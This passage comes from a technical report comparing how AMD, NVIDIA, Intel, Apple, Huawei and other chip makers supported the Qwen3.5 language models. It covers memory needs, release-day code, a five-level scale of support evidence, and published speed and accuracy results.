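| Fixed matrices in the linear layers | 0.19 GB | none |
| Total for one conversation | 8.24 GB | 32.21 GB |

The linear layers therefore save about 24 GB per conversation at the full length, or three quarters of the total. The 0.19 GB is for 45 layers, each with 64 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, at SGLang's default of four bytes per number. Storing the keys and values at 8 bits would cut the saving to about 12 GB. These figures are for a single copy of the keys and values, but engines that spread the model over eight GPUs may keep several.

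Software can easily get this wrong. In a discussion on Qwen's page for the model, a user posted an estimate from hf-mem, a tool that calculates memory needs. Another user, YouJiacheng, noticed that the estimate of 30 kB per token at 8 bits was twice the correct figure. The tool had counted all 60 layers as full attention and used half the real size for keys and values. Its developer corrected both mistakes.

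For short texts, a linear layer uses more memory than a full-attention layer. Its matrices take up 4.2 MB however short the conversation is, while a full-attention layer reaches that size only at 2,048 tokens. A server handling many short conversations can run out of space for the matrices. According to vLLM's recipe, a single MI355X has room for the matrices of about 296 requests, but vLLM prepares for 1,024 requests at once by default. The server won't start until the operator lowers that number.

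Alibaba Cloud's release post also reports that the 397B-A17B produces output 3.5 times as fast as Qwen3-235B-A22B with 32,000 tokens of text, and 7.2 times as fast with 256,000. Linear attention should widen the gap as the text gets longer. But the post doesn't name the chip, and a vendor with slow kernels wouldn't see the same gains.

### How support can exist on release day

Chip makers often announce "day-0 support", meaning a model runs on their hardware on the day of its release. They can do this because much of the work happens before then, some of it in public.

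The most important preparation for Qwen3.5 was work on an older model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which has the same kind of hybrid attention. Anyone who had written good kernels for that model had already done the hardest part of supporting Qwen3.5. Qwen's release log dates Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B to 11 September 2025, and Transformers supported it by October, according to the release notes *New model additions*.

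Code to support Qwen3.5 itself appeared about a week before the weights. JJJYmmm (2026), in *[MODEL] support qwen3.5 series*, submitted it to llama.cpp on 9 February, after testing text and images with preview weights from the Qwen team, and the project merged it into its main version the next day. The training toolkit ms-swift also merged support on 10 February, in pull request 8016. The Transformers code was public by 9 February, since JJJYmmm linked to it, and became part of version 5.2.0, whose release notes are titled *New Model additions*.

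Access to the preview weights made a difference. Another llama.cpp developer, pwilkin, had been working on Qwen3.5 support without them, and JJJYmmm wrote that a lot was still missing from that work, including image input and the mapping of the weights. JJJYmmm also wrote that "we" had decided to simplify an awkward arrangement of weights from Qwen3-Next in the official release, which suggests that JJJYmmm is a member of the Qwen team. A llama.cpp developer had run into that arrangement the month before, so the engine developers also had some influence on the model's format.

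Release-day support requires development versions of some engines and may still be slow. Georgi Gerganov, the founder of llama.cpp, said when he approved the project's code that he would improve the linear attention in a later change.

### A scale for judging support

"Supports Qwen3.5" can mean anything from a successful demonstration to software a company could rely on. The scale below separates the main kinds of evidence.

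| Level | Evidence | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announcement | The vendor states that the model runs | Which model and chip, and any way to check |
| 2. Published recipe | Commands, software versions and the number of chips | The code, if it is in a private build |
| 3. Upstream code | Support in the engine's main public version | Proof that the results are correct and fast |
| 4. Measurements | Accuracy and speed on a named chip | Results for other models, text lengths and features |
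| 5. Training | Working fine-tuning as well as inference | Evidence that anyone uses it |

A vendor can skip levels, for example by adding upstream code without announcing anything. Its level can also differ between models and between features such as images and multi-token prediction.

Upstream code ranks above a recipe because it tends to last. Other developers can review it, and the project's automatic tests can catch later changes that break it. Someone has to keep copying improvements into a vendor's separate branch, as ChuanLi1101 proposed to do for AMD's branch in March, a month after the release.

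Accuracy results apply only to the chip they were measured on. Before the vLLM project merged wxsIcey's change, a reviewer started an automated accuracy test of Qwen3.5 models on NVIDIA's B200, and it passed. That is much stronger evidence than running two prompts on an A100, but it couldn't show whether the problem on Intel hardware was fixed.

Speed on a single chip can vary widely with the choice of attention kernel. vLLM's recipe compares two kernels running the same 4-bit model on an MI355X. With a prompt of about 200 tokens, they are almost equal, at 116 and 119 tokens per second. With a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, vLLM's default kernel drops to 19 tokens per second, while the other stays at 117. A vendor that published only the short test would mislead readers about the model's speed on long documents.

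Training needs more kernels than inference and far more memory. It runs the model forwards and then backwards to work out how each parameter should change, so every operation needs a second kernel for the backward step. Training all the parameters with Adam, a common method, typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or more than 6 TB for the largest model, although training an adapter takes much less. ms-swift's *Qwen3.5 Best Practices* refers Ascend users to separate notes on replacing the linear-attention kernels. ModelScope's *Releases* lists Qwen3.5 training on Ascend as a later addition, and users have to change a setting for it to work with one of the two training backends.

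## What did NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple provide for Qwen3.5?

AMD published instructions for running the largest Qwen3.5 model on the day of its release, and NVIDIA dates its own 4-bit version to the day after. Intel added support in stages from March 2026 onwards, mostly for the smaller models. Apple doesn't seem to have announced anything, and Qwen3.5 runs on Macs largely because volunteers converted it.

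### AMD's release-day article

In *Day 0 Support for Qwen 3.5 on AMD Instinct GPUs*, dated 16 February, AMD (2026) announced support on its MI300X, MI325X and MI35X-series data-centre GPUs. AMD credited close collaboration with the Qwen team, which is consistent with its containers (ready-made packages with everything an engine needs) predating the announcement. The vLLM container is from 11 February and the SGLang container is from 15 February.

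In the SGLang instructions, the user downloads the container, starts a server with the 397B-A17B, tries Qwen's text, image and video examples, and then checks the model's accuracy. The vLLM instructions are almost the same, except that the user also has to install a development version of Transformers. Both server commands split each layer across eight GPUs.

The SGLang container is labelled for the MI300 series, so owners of the newer MI35X cards needed a different one. The first outside test, on 20 February, used an MI35X container dated two days after the release. AMD may have had an earlier one, but the article doesn't mention it.

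AMD needed little new code for the linear attention because vLLM's kernels for it were already written in Triton and, according to AMD, worked on its GPUs without changes. For the routed experts, AMD used AITER, its library of kernels tuned for its GPUs. It used its standard libraries for the shared expert and the vision encoder.

The article's description of the model is less reliable than its commands. It gives 8 experts out of 64 as an example of expert routing, but the 397B-A17B uses 10 out of 512. The smaller numbers look like default values from the model code.

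For the accuracy check, AMD provides the expected score and a command that runs GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. This is a sensible way to find out whether a new setup is badly broken. It can't reveal faults in processing images or very long texts, because the questions are short and contain no images.

AMD also wrote that all its support code was already upstream and that the next regular releases of SGLang and vLLM would run Qwen3.5 on its GPUs. That puts AMD at level 3 of the five-step scale on release day. AMD promised much higher throughput on texts above 32,000 tokens but gave no speed measurements.

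### AMD's speed after release

The release-day software was slow on AMD's MI355X. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, tested the 8-bit version of the 397B-A17B on that chip on 20 February and again in April and May, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Its *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports that throughput rose 19-fold over the three months, from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second per GPU, when each user received 40 tokens per second.

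The 19-fold gain is at 40 tokens per second per user, the most favourable point for the comparison, because the February setup could barely reach that speed, with four requests on eight GPUs. A server can handle more users at once if each gets a slower answer. At 20 tokens per second per user, throughput rose from 1,259 to 4,861, or 3.9 times.

Using fewer GPUs also made a large difference. SemiAnalysis ran the model across eight GPUs in February and across two or four in April. With four requests at a time, two GPUs in April gave each user 64 tokens per second, compared with 41 from eight GPUs in February. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the improvement to three kernel changes by AMD engineers, but the engineers reported total throughput gains of 30%, 4.6% and 1.9%, each at a different load. SemiAnalysis has no February result for two GPUs, so part of the gain may already have been available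 in February.

Until 23 March, SGLang used slow general-purpose code for a simple normalisation step on AMD's GPUs. The 30% change replaced that code with AMD's own kernel, which "day-0 support" had left out. The GSM8K score rose from 94.3% to 95.5% at the same time, but that is only about 16 more correct answers out of 1,319 and could be chance.

By November, AMD's chip was about level with NVIDIA's B200 in SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Chip comparison*. This test replays AI coding agents' sessions. The server can reuse most of each prompt, so the numbers are far higher than in the earlier test.

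| Tokens per second for each user | B200, tokens per second per GPU | MI355X, tokens per second per GPU | B200, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 34,902 | 36,186 | $0.014 | $0.012 |
| 196 | 20,578 | 18,291 | $0.023 | $0.023 |
| 278 | 9,469 | 8,683 | $0.051 | $0.048 |

The B200 produces 18% to 38% more tokens per megawatt. The costs are SemiAnalysis' estimates and depend on its assumed hourly cost for each chip.

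AMD has also published compressed versions of the model. Its *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-MoE-MXFP4* uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format that the MI350 and MI355 can process directly. It scored 97.27 on GSM8K, compared with 97.95 for Qwen's 8-bit version. AMD made another version in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which AMD's chips can only emulate in software. This version scored 94.84, compared with 95.38 for the 8-bit version, and had 12 downloads in a month.

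The same 8-bit model scored 97.95 on GSM8K in one of AMD's tests and 95.38 in the other. The difference between the two test setups is about four times the loss from compression, so GSM8K scores from different pages shouldn't be compared. AMD also provides a 4-bit version of the 35B-A3B, a model that far more people can afford to run, and lists it for the MI300 as well as the newer chips.

### NVIDIA's files, hosting and training tools

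SGLang and vLLM run on NVIDIA's GPUs by default, so NVIDIA had less need for release-day instructions. It concentrated on compressed models, hosted access and fine-tuning tools.

NVIDIA gives 17 February as the release date of its NVFP4 version of the 397B-A17B. The sample SGLang command uses four GPUs from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. On each of seven tests, covering areas including science, programming, mathematics and long documents, the NVFP4 version scored within 1.2 percentage points of the 8-bit version. It did better on four and worse on two. Rounding the weights more coarsely shouldn't improve a model, so most of these differences are probably noise.

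NVIDIA released a second version on 29 June. It kept the routed experts at 4 bits but also reduced the attention layers to 8 bits, and NVIDIA tested it on the newer B300. Its scores on six tests were within 1.4 points of the 8-bit version's. The second version had 10,266 downloads in a month, less than 4% as many as the first. One reason may be that the sample command on its page loads the first version's repository, so anyone who copies the command adds a download to the first version instead.

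NVIDIA's main announcement, *Develop Native Multimodal Agents with Qwen3.5 VLM Using NVIDIA GPU-Accelerated Endpoints*, came later. It offered developers free access to the 397B-A17B on NVIDIA's own Blackwell GPUs, through a web page or an API. It also promoted NIM, NVIDIA's containers for companies that want to run a model on their own servers or in a cloud. Ellis (2026) reported the announcement on 27 February, 11 days after the model's release, in *NVIDIA Deploys Alibaba Qwen3.5 VLM on Blackwell GPUs for AI Agent Development*.

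The post is the clearest evidence of training support from any of the four companies. It describes how to fine-tune the 397B-A17B with NeMo Automodel, NVIDIA's training library, either by changing all the parameters or by training a small adapter. A linked tutorial adapts Qwen3.5 to questions about radiology images. In the post, "Day 0" means that the library can load models from the Hub as soon as they appear, without converting them. The post gives no training speeds and no results for the adapted model.

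NVIDIA also supported two medium-sized models. It hosted the 122B-A10B from March and published a 4-bit version with a command for running it on a single GPU. It also offers a NIM container for the 35B-A3B (NVIDIA, 2026).

vLLM (2026) published the most detailed speed test on NVIDIA's hardware in August. The team ran NVIDIA's 4-bit version of the largest model on GB200 chips and reached 25,000 tokens per second per GPU. They used separate GPUs for processing prompts and generating answers. The team thanks ten contributors, including five from NVIDIA and one from Alibaba.

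The 25,000 tokens per second include both input and output. Each prompt had 8,192 tokens and each answer had 1,024, so only about a ninth of the total, or roughly 2,800 tokens per second, was new text. The team also tuned the system for total throughput rather than the speed each user sees. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · GB200 NVL72 · Precision Comparison* measured 6,014 tokens per second per GPU with the 8-bit version when each user received 118 tokens per second, but only 818 when each user received 283.

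Making the system fast took months of detailed work. A new Gated DeltaNet kernel for processing prompts was up to 5.9 times as fast as the Triton kernel in isolation, but it made prompt processing only 13% faster for the whole model, because most of the time goes to other operations. A feature essential to the final speed had two timing bugs that reduced the model's accuracy to zero until developers fixed them. The finished system scored 88% on GSM8K in every configuration, the same as an ordinary vLLM server in that team's test.

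### Intel's gradual support

Intel published an article on the day the older Qwen3 was released, covering laptops, Xeon server processors and Gaudi 3, its AI chip for data centres. In it, Intel claimed to be the only company with release-day support on an NPU, the small AI processor built into recent PCs. There seems to be no equivalent article for Qwen3.5, and the Intel releases for Qwen3.5 described below don't cover Gaudi.

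The earliest dated support for Intel's own hardware came in March 2026, when Intel added the 27B, 35B-A3B and 122B-A10B, at 8 or 4 bits, to *LLM Scaler*, its containerized software package for Arc Pro B60 graphics cards. Intel built this package on vLLM 0.14. The main version of vLLM supports the 35B-A3B only from release 0.17, so Intel must have added the Qwen3.5 code to its own copy of the older release.

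Upstream vLLM also supports Intel hardware, at least for the 35B-A3B. Its *Qwen/Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* page gives instructions for Xeon 6 processors and for four Arc Pro B60 or B70 cards, and states that developers validated the model on the cards. The B60 has 24 GB of memory and the B70 has 32 GB, so four of either can hold the roughly 70 GB of 16-bit weights. The sample command for the cards limits the text to 8,192 tokens, compared with 262,144 for NVIDIA's H200, and turns off an optimisation that normally makes generation faster.

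PC users had to wait longer for support in OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models on its processors and graphics chips. Version 2026.1, released in April, added Qwen3-VL but not Qwen3.5. rkazants (2026), in *[OpenVINO] Support Qwen3.5, Qwen3.5-MoE and Qwen3.6*, proposed the code that connects Qwen3.5 to OpenVINO through Hugging Face's tools on 15 April, replacing an earlier attempt. Version 2026.2 added the Qwen3.5 family in late May, more than three months after the first Qwen3.5 release. It supported the models only on CPUs and GPUs, whereas Intel had supported Qwen3 on NPUs from the day it was released.

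The linear attention is a likely reason for the delay, because OpenVINO translates a model into its own format and so needs its own version of every operation. Intel later listed better stability, speed and accuracy for "Qwen3.5/3.6 with linear attention" in version 2026.3, which suggests that the first version had problems. Support for the next generation came faster, with OpenVINO adding Qwen3.8-27B on 16 September, about a month after the model's release (OpenVINO, 2026).

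Few people seem to have used *Qwen3.5-9B-fp16-ov*, Intel's own conversion for its OpenVINO toolkit. It had 17 downloads in a month, while the original 9B model had millions.

Intel's 4-bit models on the Hub are much more popular, but they are poor evidence of support for Intel's chips. Intel made its version of the 397B-A17B by simply rounding the weights, and the sample command runs it on a single device, although even at 4 bits the weights are far too large for any Arc card. Intel provided a more carefully tuned version of the 122B-A10B but warned that nobody had validated it. Other companies' chips can also run these files. In *Qwen3.5 27B optimisation thread starting at 30+ t/s TP=1*, on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported about 30 tokens per second with Intel's 4-bit version of the 27B.

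Few measurements exist for Intel hardware. *Intel Arc Pro B70 32GB Achieves 12 Tokens/Sec on Qwen 3.5-27B*, a short item about users' tests, reports about 12 tokens per second for a 4-bit version on one card, after "extensive debugging". That is fast enough to read along with, but slow for a model that often reasons at length before it answers. Intel's own laptop tests, published in July and mainly for Qwen3.6, used a faster generation method that could handle only text and one request at a time. None of these tests resolves the accuracy problem that a developer had found with the 9B on Intel hardware in March.

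### Apple and the volunteers

Apple does not appear to have announced support for Qwen3.5. Its contribution was MLX, an open-source framework that volunteers used to convert Qwen3.5. They published the converted models on the Hub, many of them under a shared account called mlx-community.

Apple may have played a somewhat larger part than that suggests. mlx-community's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-nvfp4 (MLX)* tells users to install the main version of mlx-lm, a program for running text models that Apple's machine-learning researchers host on GitHub. The code for running Qwen3.5 was therefore in a repository that Apple controlled, though Apple may not have written it.

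Image support depended on a separate project, mlx-vlm. The uploader of *Qwen3.5-4B-MLX-4bit* converted the model with an unfinished branch of mlx-vlm that fixed several Qwen3.5 problems, including how it handled the routers in the mixture-of-experts models. The model's page directs users to Prince, a volunteer known as Blaizzy, for a possibly better conversion. mlx-community's *Qwen3.5-9B-MLX-8bit* came from the same branch. On the five-step scale, the early image support was closer to a published recipe than to upstream code.

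A Mac's memory, which the processor and graphics cores share, mostly determines which models it can run. The 4-bit version of the 4B takes up about 2.9 GB, so it fits on nearly any recent Mac. *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (3bit MLX Quantization)*, by faelfernandes, uses 3-bit weights to keep ordinary Macs from running out of memory. The weights still need at least 13 GB, which is too much for a Mac with 8 GB and tight on one with 16 GB.

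Even the largest model can run on an expensive Mac. The text-only 4-bit conversion from mlx-community takes up about 223 GB and requires a machine with at least 256 GB of memory, such as a Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip. In a user benchmark on oMLX's site, an M3 Ultra with 512 GB generated 34 tokens per second after a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, using 211 GB. In another oMLX benchmark, the same type of machine generated 24 tokens per second with a version that needed 395 GB.

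Those speeds are comfortable for one person, but the Mac read the prompt at only about 500 tokens per second, so it took eight seconds to start answering. At that rate, it would need more than three minutes to read a 100,000-token document.

### Why American chip makers support a Chinese model

Chip makers earn money when people buy their hardware to run a model, whoever trained it. NVIDIA develops a competing model family, Nemotron, but it still profits when a company buys its GPUs to run Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5's Apache 2.0 licence also lets NVIDIA package the model in a NIM container and distribute the container under NVIDIA's own terms.

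AMD has an additional reason to support Qwen3.5. Most developers write for NVIDIA's chips first, so AMD has to show that popular models run on its hardware without much effort. In its release-day article, which is partly a sales pitch, AMD emphasises the large memory of its GPUs and promises companies freedom from "vendor lock-in". The 397B-A17B is large enough to demonstrate the memory advantage well. In SGLang's guide, its 16-bit weights need half as many AMD MI355X cards as NVIDIA B200s.

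AMD and NVIDIA each published more than 200 new model repositories on the Hub in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, according to Hugging Face's summer report. According to baeke.info's (2026) summary of the report, hardware vendors use open weights to demonstrate their chips. The repository counts overstate the number of distinct models because one model can have several repositories. For example, AMD has at least three 4-bit versions of the 397B-A17B, and NVIDIA has two.

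The report also found that most American releases above 100 billion parameters were built on Chinese models. According to 华尔街见闻, these include quantised versions, format conversions and adaptations to particular chips as well as fine-tunes. AMD uploaded many converted models of that size but no original ones. The main American originals were Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. The finding therefore reflects which large models American chip makers consider worth supporting more than how American companies develop new ones.

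Support for one Qwen generation can also help with the next. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which Alibaba released in August, uses the Qwen3.5 architecture, and vLLM (2026) reported that it ran without further changes. Much of the work on Gated DeltaNet kernels should also carry over, although a model with 2.4 trillion parameters needs far more memory.

### How the four companies compare

The levels in the table refer to the best-supported model for each company. The speeds come from different workloads, so they can't be compared across columns.

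| | AMD | NVIDIA | Intel | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dated support | 16 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 | March 2026 | No announcement found |
| Hardware | MI300X, MI325X, MI35X | Mainly Blackwell GPUs | Arc Pro cards, Xeon 6, PC processors and graphics | Macs with Apple's own chips |
| Models | 397B-A17B, 35B-A3B | 397B-A17B, 122B-A10B, 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B, 35B-A3B, 27B, 9B | 397B-A17B, 35B-A3B, 9B and 4B, converted by volunteers |
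| Software | SGLang, vLLM | SGLang, vLLM, NIM, NeMo Automodel | LLM Scaler, vLLM, OpenVINO | MLX, mlx-lm, mlx-vlm |
| Number formats | 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit (MXFP4) | 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit | 8-bit, 4-bit, 3-bit |
| Accuracy | 4-bit version 0.7 points below 8-bit on GSM8K | 4-bit versions within 1.4 points of 8-bit on all published tests | Fault with the 9B reported in March | No scores published with the conversions |
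| Speed | 3,660 tokens per second per MI355X (397B-A17B, May) | 25,000 tokens per second per GB200 GPU, including prompts (397B-A17B, August) | About 12 tokens per second on one Arc Pro B70 (27B, user report) | 34 tokens per second on an M3 Ultra (397B-A17B, user report) |
| Level reached | 4, measurements | 5, training | 3, upstream code | 3, upstream code for text, without an announcement |

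## What did Huawei, Moore Threads, MetaX and Hygon provide for Qwen3.5?

Huawei's Ascend chips have public code, step-by-step guides, accuracy scores and some speed figures for Qwen3.5. Moore Threads announced support the day after the first release, but it doesn't seem to have published anything that outsiders could check. MetaX and Hygon don't appear to have announced Qwen3.5 support, although MetaX's chips can probably run the model.

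### The companies and the export controls

Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and phones, also designs the Ascend processors and sells them in Atlas servers and cards. Moore Threads, based in Beijing, makes GPUs for graphics and AI, and its flagship AI chip is the MTT S5000. MetaX, from Shanghai, makes the C500 series of data-centre GPUs. Hygon makes server processors and a line of AI accelerators called DCUs.

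Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and has changed the rules several times. A Chinese company can download Qwen3.5 freely, but it can't be sure which NVIDIA or AMD chips it will be able to buy next year. If the model runs well on Chinese chips, the company can plan without knowing how the US rules will change.

The controls also give Chinese chip makers a reason to announce support quickly. Five days before Qwen3.5 came out, Hygon promoted its work on GLM-5, another Chinese model, as "domestic computing power + domestic large models", according to GMT8 Press' *Hai Guang Information's DCU completes the first launch synchronous adaptation* (2026). Moore Threads used similar language about Qwen3.5.

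Chinese chip designers also have limited access to the most advanced factories, which makes it harder for them to match NVIDIA's newest products. EvoKernel's *沐曦 曦云 C500*, a third-party data sheet based on the vendor's figures, lists 64 GB of memory for MetaX's C500. The Ascend processors in Huawei's A2 and A3 servers also have 64 GB each, compared with 141 GB for NVIDIA's H200 and 288 GB for AMD's MI355X. A model as large as the 397B-A17B therefore needs more of these Chinese chips than of NVIDIA's or AMD's, and its speed depends more on the connections between them.

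### Moore Threads' announcement

On 17 February 2026, Moore Threads announced on WeChat that it had fully adapted Qwen3.5 to the MTT S5000. According to the statement, republished in Wallstreetcn's *Moore Threads quickly completes full adaptation to the Qwen 3.5 model* (2026), developers can write kernels for the chip in MUSA C, the company's own programming language, or write them in Triton and compile them with Triton-MUSA. For long texts, Moore Threads optimised the model's mix of linear and full attention with muDNN, its library of standard routines, and MATE, an open-source library of kernels.

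TechNode reported that the company claimed to support training, inference and quantised deployment, in 16-bit (FP16 and BF16) and 4-bit (INT4) formats.

Moore Threads could plausibly have had the model running within a day. If Triton-MUSA is reliable, the company could have reused vLLM's Triton kernels for the linear attention, as AMD did. It also had five months to practise on Qwen3-Next, the earlier hybrid model.

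But the announcement leaves out nearly everything a buyer would need. It doesn't name a model size, though Moore Threads presumably meant the 397B-A17B, the only size public that day. That model is far too large for a single card, but the company didn't say how many cards it used. It described the inference as "high-performance" without giving a speed, and it didn't publish an accuracy score or a command to start the model. Some of the relevant kernels may be in MATE, where anyone could inspect them, but the announcement doesn't link to the Qwen3.5 code.

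The training claim is the hardest to assess because Moore Threads gave no example of a Qwen3.5 model it had trained or fine-tuned on the S5000. Training needs more kernels and far more memory than inference. The company may have meant only that its software can handle training in principle.

This puts Moore Threads at level 1 (an announcement) on the five-step scale. AMD had published containers, commands and an accuracy check a day earlier.

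### How Ascend support became public

Huawei often announces support for a new model almost immediately. Pandaily's *Huawei Ascend Achieves Zero-Day Adaptation for Alibaba Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B Model* (2025) reports that Huawei claimed this for an earlier Qwen vision model on 4 October 2025. A few days earlier, Huawei had adapted DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the evening of its release and published the inference code and kernels. Huawei may have made a similar claim for Qwen3.5, but the earliest detailed evidence dates from about a week after the first release.

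In late February, after Qwen had posted its three medium-sized models, the Chinese model-sharing site Modelers published tutorials for running them and the 397B-A17B on Ascend. In Modelers' *魔乐社区上线Qwen3.5全家桶!基于vLLM Ascend的昇腾部署教程已就位*, users download a special container as a file and load it by hand. A guide on Huawei Computing's CSDN page for the small models, evidently from early March, uses a container file with the same name. Ascend was then at level 2, with a published recipe that depended on a separate build.

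The code then moved into vllm-ascend, a plugin that lets vLLM run on Ascend chips. The project merged its guides for the 27B and 397B-A17B on 17 March, in pull request 7313, a month after the first release. The guides list v0.17.0rc1, a release candidate (a test version published before the final one), as the first version to support either model.

vllm-ascend is separate from vLLM's main code, but it belongs to the same open-source project and anyone can inspect it, so it's reasonable to count it as upstream. vLLM has since added Ascend instructions to its main Qwen3.5-397B-A17B recipe, which also covers NVIDIA and AMD. SGLang supports Ascend too. An undated tutorial from AtomGit AI, a Chinese hosting site for code and models, runs the 122B-A10B with public SGLang containers for the A2 and A3 servers.

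Early support was limited. A guide to Qwen3.5-27B on the hosting site GitCode, probably from the first weeks, lists only the A3 as supported hardware and marks 8-bit quantisation, multi-token prediction and the reuse of shared prompts as unavailable. The current guide, vLLM's *Qwen3.5-27B/Qwen3.6-27B*, also covers the A2 and includes 8-bit weights and multi-token prediction.

Support for Huawei's smaller cards took longer. Ascend-SACT's *Qwen3.5-27B基于vLLMAscend框架部署指导* describes running the 27B on four Atlas 300I Duo cards with a nightly build of vLLM Ascend, because no numbered version supported that combination yet. vLLM Ascend v0.23.0rc1 added that support, along with support for the 2B, 4B and 9B on the 300I Duo and the Atlas 200I Pro.

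The sample commands in the vllm-ascend guides download the models from ModelScope, so people who follow them don't add to Qwen3.5's download count on Hugging Face. Most of the compressed versions come from a ModelScope account called Eco-Tech.

### How many Ascend chips the largest model needs

The vllm-ascend guide for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lists how many servers to use for each format. The 950DT in the table is a newer Ascend product, which the plugin supports from v0.23.0rc1.

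| Server | Memory | Servers at 16 bits | Servers at 8 bits | Servers at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 800 A2 | 8 × 64 GB = 512 GB | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Atlas 800 A3 | 16 × 64 GB = 1,024 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 950DT | 8 × 96 GB = 768 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At 16 bits, the model needs 32 of the A2's processors, compared with eight NVIDIA H200s or four AMD MI355Xs in SGLang's guide. The vllm-ascend figures include a lot of spare memory, though. The 807 GB of weights would fit on a single A3 server, but the vllm-ascend guide recommends two, presumably to leave space for users' conversations and temporary data.

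SGLang's Ascend tutorial lists one A2 server or half an A3 as the minimum recommended setup for a 236 GB version with 4-bit weights. The vllm-ascend guide specifies twice as much hardware for the same kind of file. A buyer comparing costs would need to know which of the two setups can handle the expected number of users.

The older Ascend chips, the A2 and A3, also use different compressed files from the 950DT. Their 4-bit version stores the weights at 4 bits but calculates with 8-bit numbers. The 950DT can run a version that uses the 4-bit MXFP4 format for both weights and calculations.

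### Accuracy on Ascend

The 8-bit version of the 397B-A17B scored 96.74% on the GSM8K maths test. This is between AMD's two results for Qwen's own 8-bit version, so it is about as expected for a working setup.

However, the vLLM guide lists exactly the same score, 96.74%, for the 27B, which would mean two very different models each answered 1,276 of the 1,319 questions correctly. This could be a coincidence, but even two equally good models would match exactly only about one time in twenty. Someone may have copied the result from one guide to the other, so I wouldn't rely on both.

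The results for the small models are more informative because they include an image test. vLLM's *Qwen3.5-Dense (Qwen3.5-2B/4B/9B)* reports these scores on the Atlas 300I Duo:

| Model | GSM8K | TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 77.71% | 76.09% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.18% | 79.08% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.30% | 82.33% |

The scores rise with model size, and the vision encoder clearly works. The testers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the GSM8K scores aren't comparable with those of the larger models. There are also no scores from another company's chip under the same settings. Such a comparison would be useful because the 300I Duo can't use BF16, the 16-bit format of Qwen's original files. It has to convert the numbers to FP16, which covers a narrower range, and converting them can introduce errors.

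### Speed on Ascend

Most Ascend guides for Qwen3.5 explain how to measure speed but give no results. The only throughput figures in vLLM's guide for the 27B model come from NVIDIA's B200, where running eight copies of the model instead of splitting one copy across eight GPUs raised total throughput from 9,500 to 95,000 tokens per second. The guide uses this result to justify a similar layout on Ascend. The result doesn't show how fast Ascend is, but the advice is probably sound because the 8-bit model takes up only about 30 GB and fits on one Ascend processor.

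The simulator document by yuyinkai includes measurements from real Ascend devices, which yuyinkai needed to check the simulator's predictions. With the 27B at 8 bits on two devices, a prompt of 3,510 tokens took 0.45 seconds and one of 16,824 tokens took 2.1 seconds. The chips processed both at about 8,000 tokens per second, so speed changed little with prompt length over this range.

When generating answers, the 27B took about 27 milliseconds per pass with one request and a text of about 4,250 tokens. Multi-token prediction was on, so each pass produced one to four tokens, depending on how many guesses were right. One user would therefore get between about 37 and 146 tokens per second. With three requests and texts of 16,500 tokens, a pass took 28 milliseconds. The 35B-A3B processed its prompt at roughly 16,000 tokens per second, about twice as fast as the 27B, but it used 4-bit weights.

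These speeds are good for a chat service with a few users, but they come from short, controlled runs and may not include some of the delays on a busy server.

SGLang publishes recommended settings for running the 397B-A17B with 4-bit weights on eight Atlas 800I A3 cards, each of which contains two processors. The settings cover two speeds, 20 milliseconds per output token (50 tokens per second for each user) and 50 milliseconds (20 tokens per second). I estimated the last column below by dividing the number of simultaneous requests by the time per token and then by the eight cards.

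| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Time per output token | Simultaneous requests | Output tokens per second per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 + 1,500 | 20 ms | 160 | 1,000 |
| 3,500 + 1,500 | 50 ms | 432 | 1,080 |
| 16,384 + 1,024 | 20 ms | 40 | 250 |
| 16,384 + 1,024 | 50 ms | 144 | 360 |
| 131,072 + 1,024 | 20 ms | 3 | 19 |
| 131,072 + 1,024 | 50 ms | 10 | 25 |
| 131,072 + 1,024, with 90% of the prompt shared | 50 ms | 40 | 100 |

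The estimates are closer to a maximum than an average because they ignore the time the cards spend processing prompts. The times per token are also such round numbers that they look like targets. Still, the table shows that Ascend can serve the largest model to many people at once if their texts are short. With very long texts, the same eight cards can serve only three people at the faster speed. It helps a lot when users share most of the prompt, for example when many of them ask about the same document.

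These numbers can't be used to compare Ascend's speed with that of the AMD and NVIDIA chips SemiAnalysis tested, because the prompt lengths, number formats and ways of counting tokens differ. SGLang also doesn't give prices or power use, so the cost per token can't be calculated.

Ascend reaches level 4 for inference because it has accuracy scores and at least some speeds on named hardware. Huawei's case for level 5, training, is weaker. ModelScope's training toolkit can train Qwen3.5 on Ascend, but yuyinkai's simulator excludes training, and there don't seem to be any published results from a Qwen3.5 model fine-tuned on Ascend.

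### Known limits on Ascend

The most serious warning in the Qwen3.5-397B-A17B guide is that the server can start normally and then run out of memory under real use. The engine tests how much memory it needs during start-up, but real requests may send more tokens to some experts than the test did. The guide recommends allowing fewer simultaneous requests, shorter texts or both.

The guide's sample settings are below the model's limits. On one A3 server, they allow 133,000 tokens per request, about half of what Qwen3.5 can handle without adjustment. On two A2 servers, they allow only 32,768 tokens per request and 16 requests per server. An operator can raise these settings if enough memory is free.

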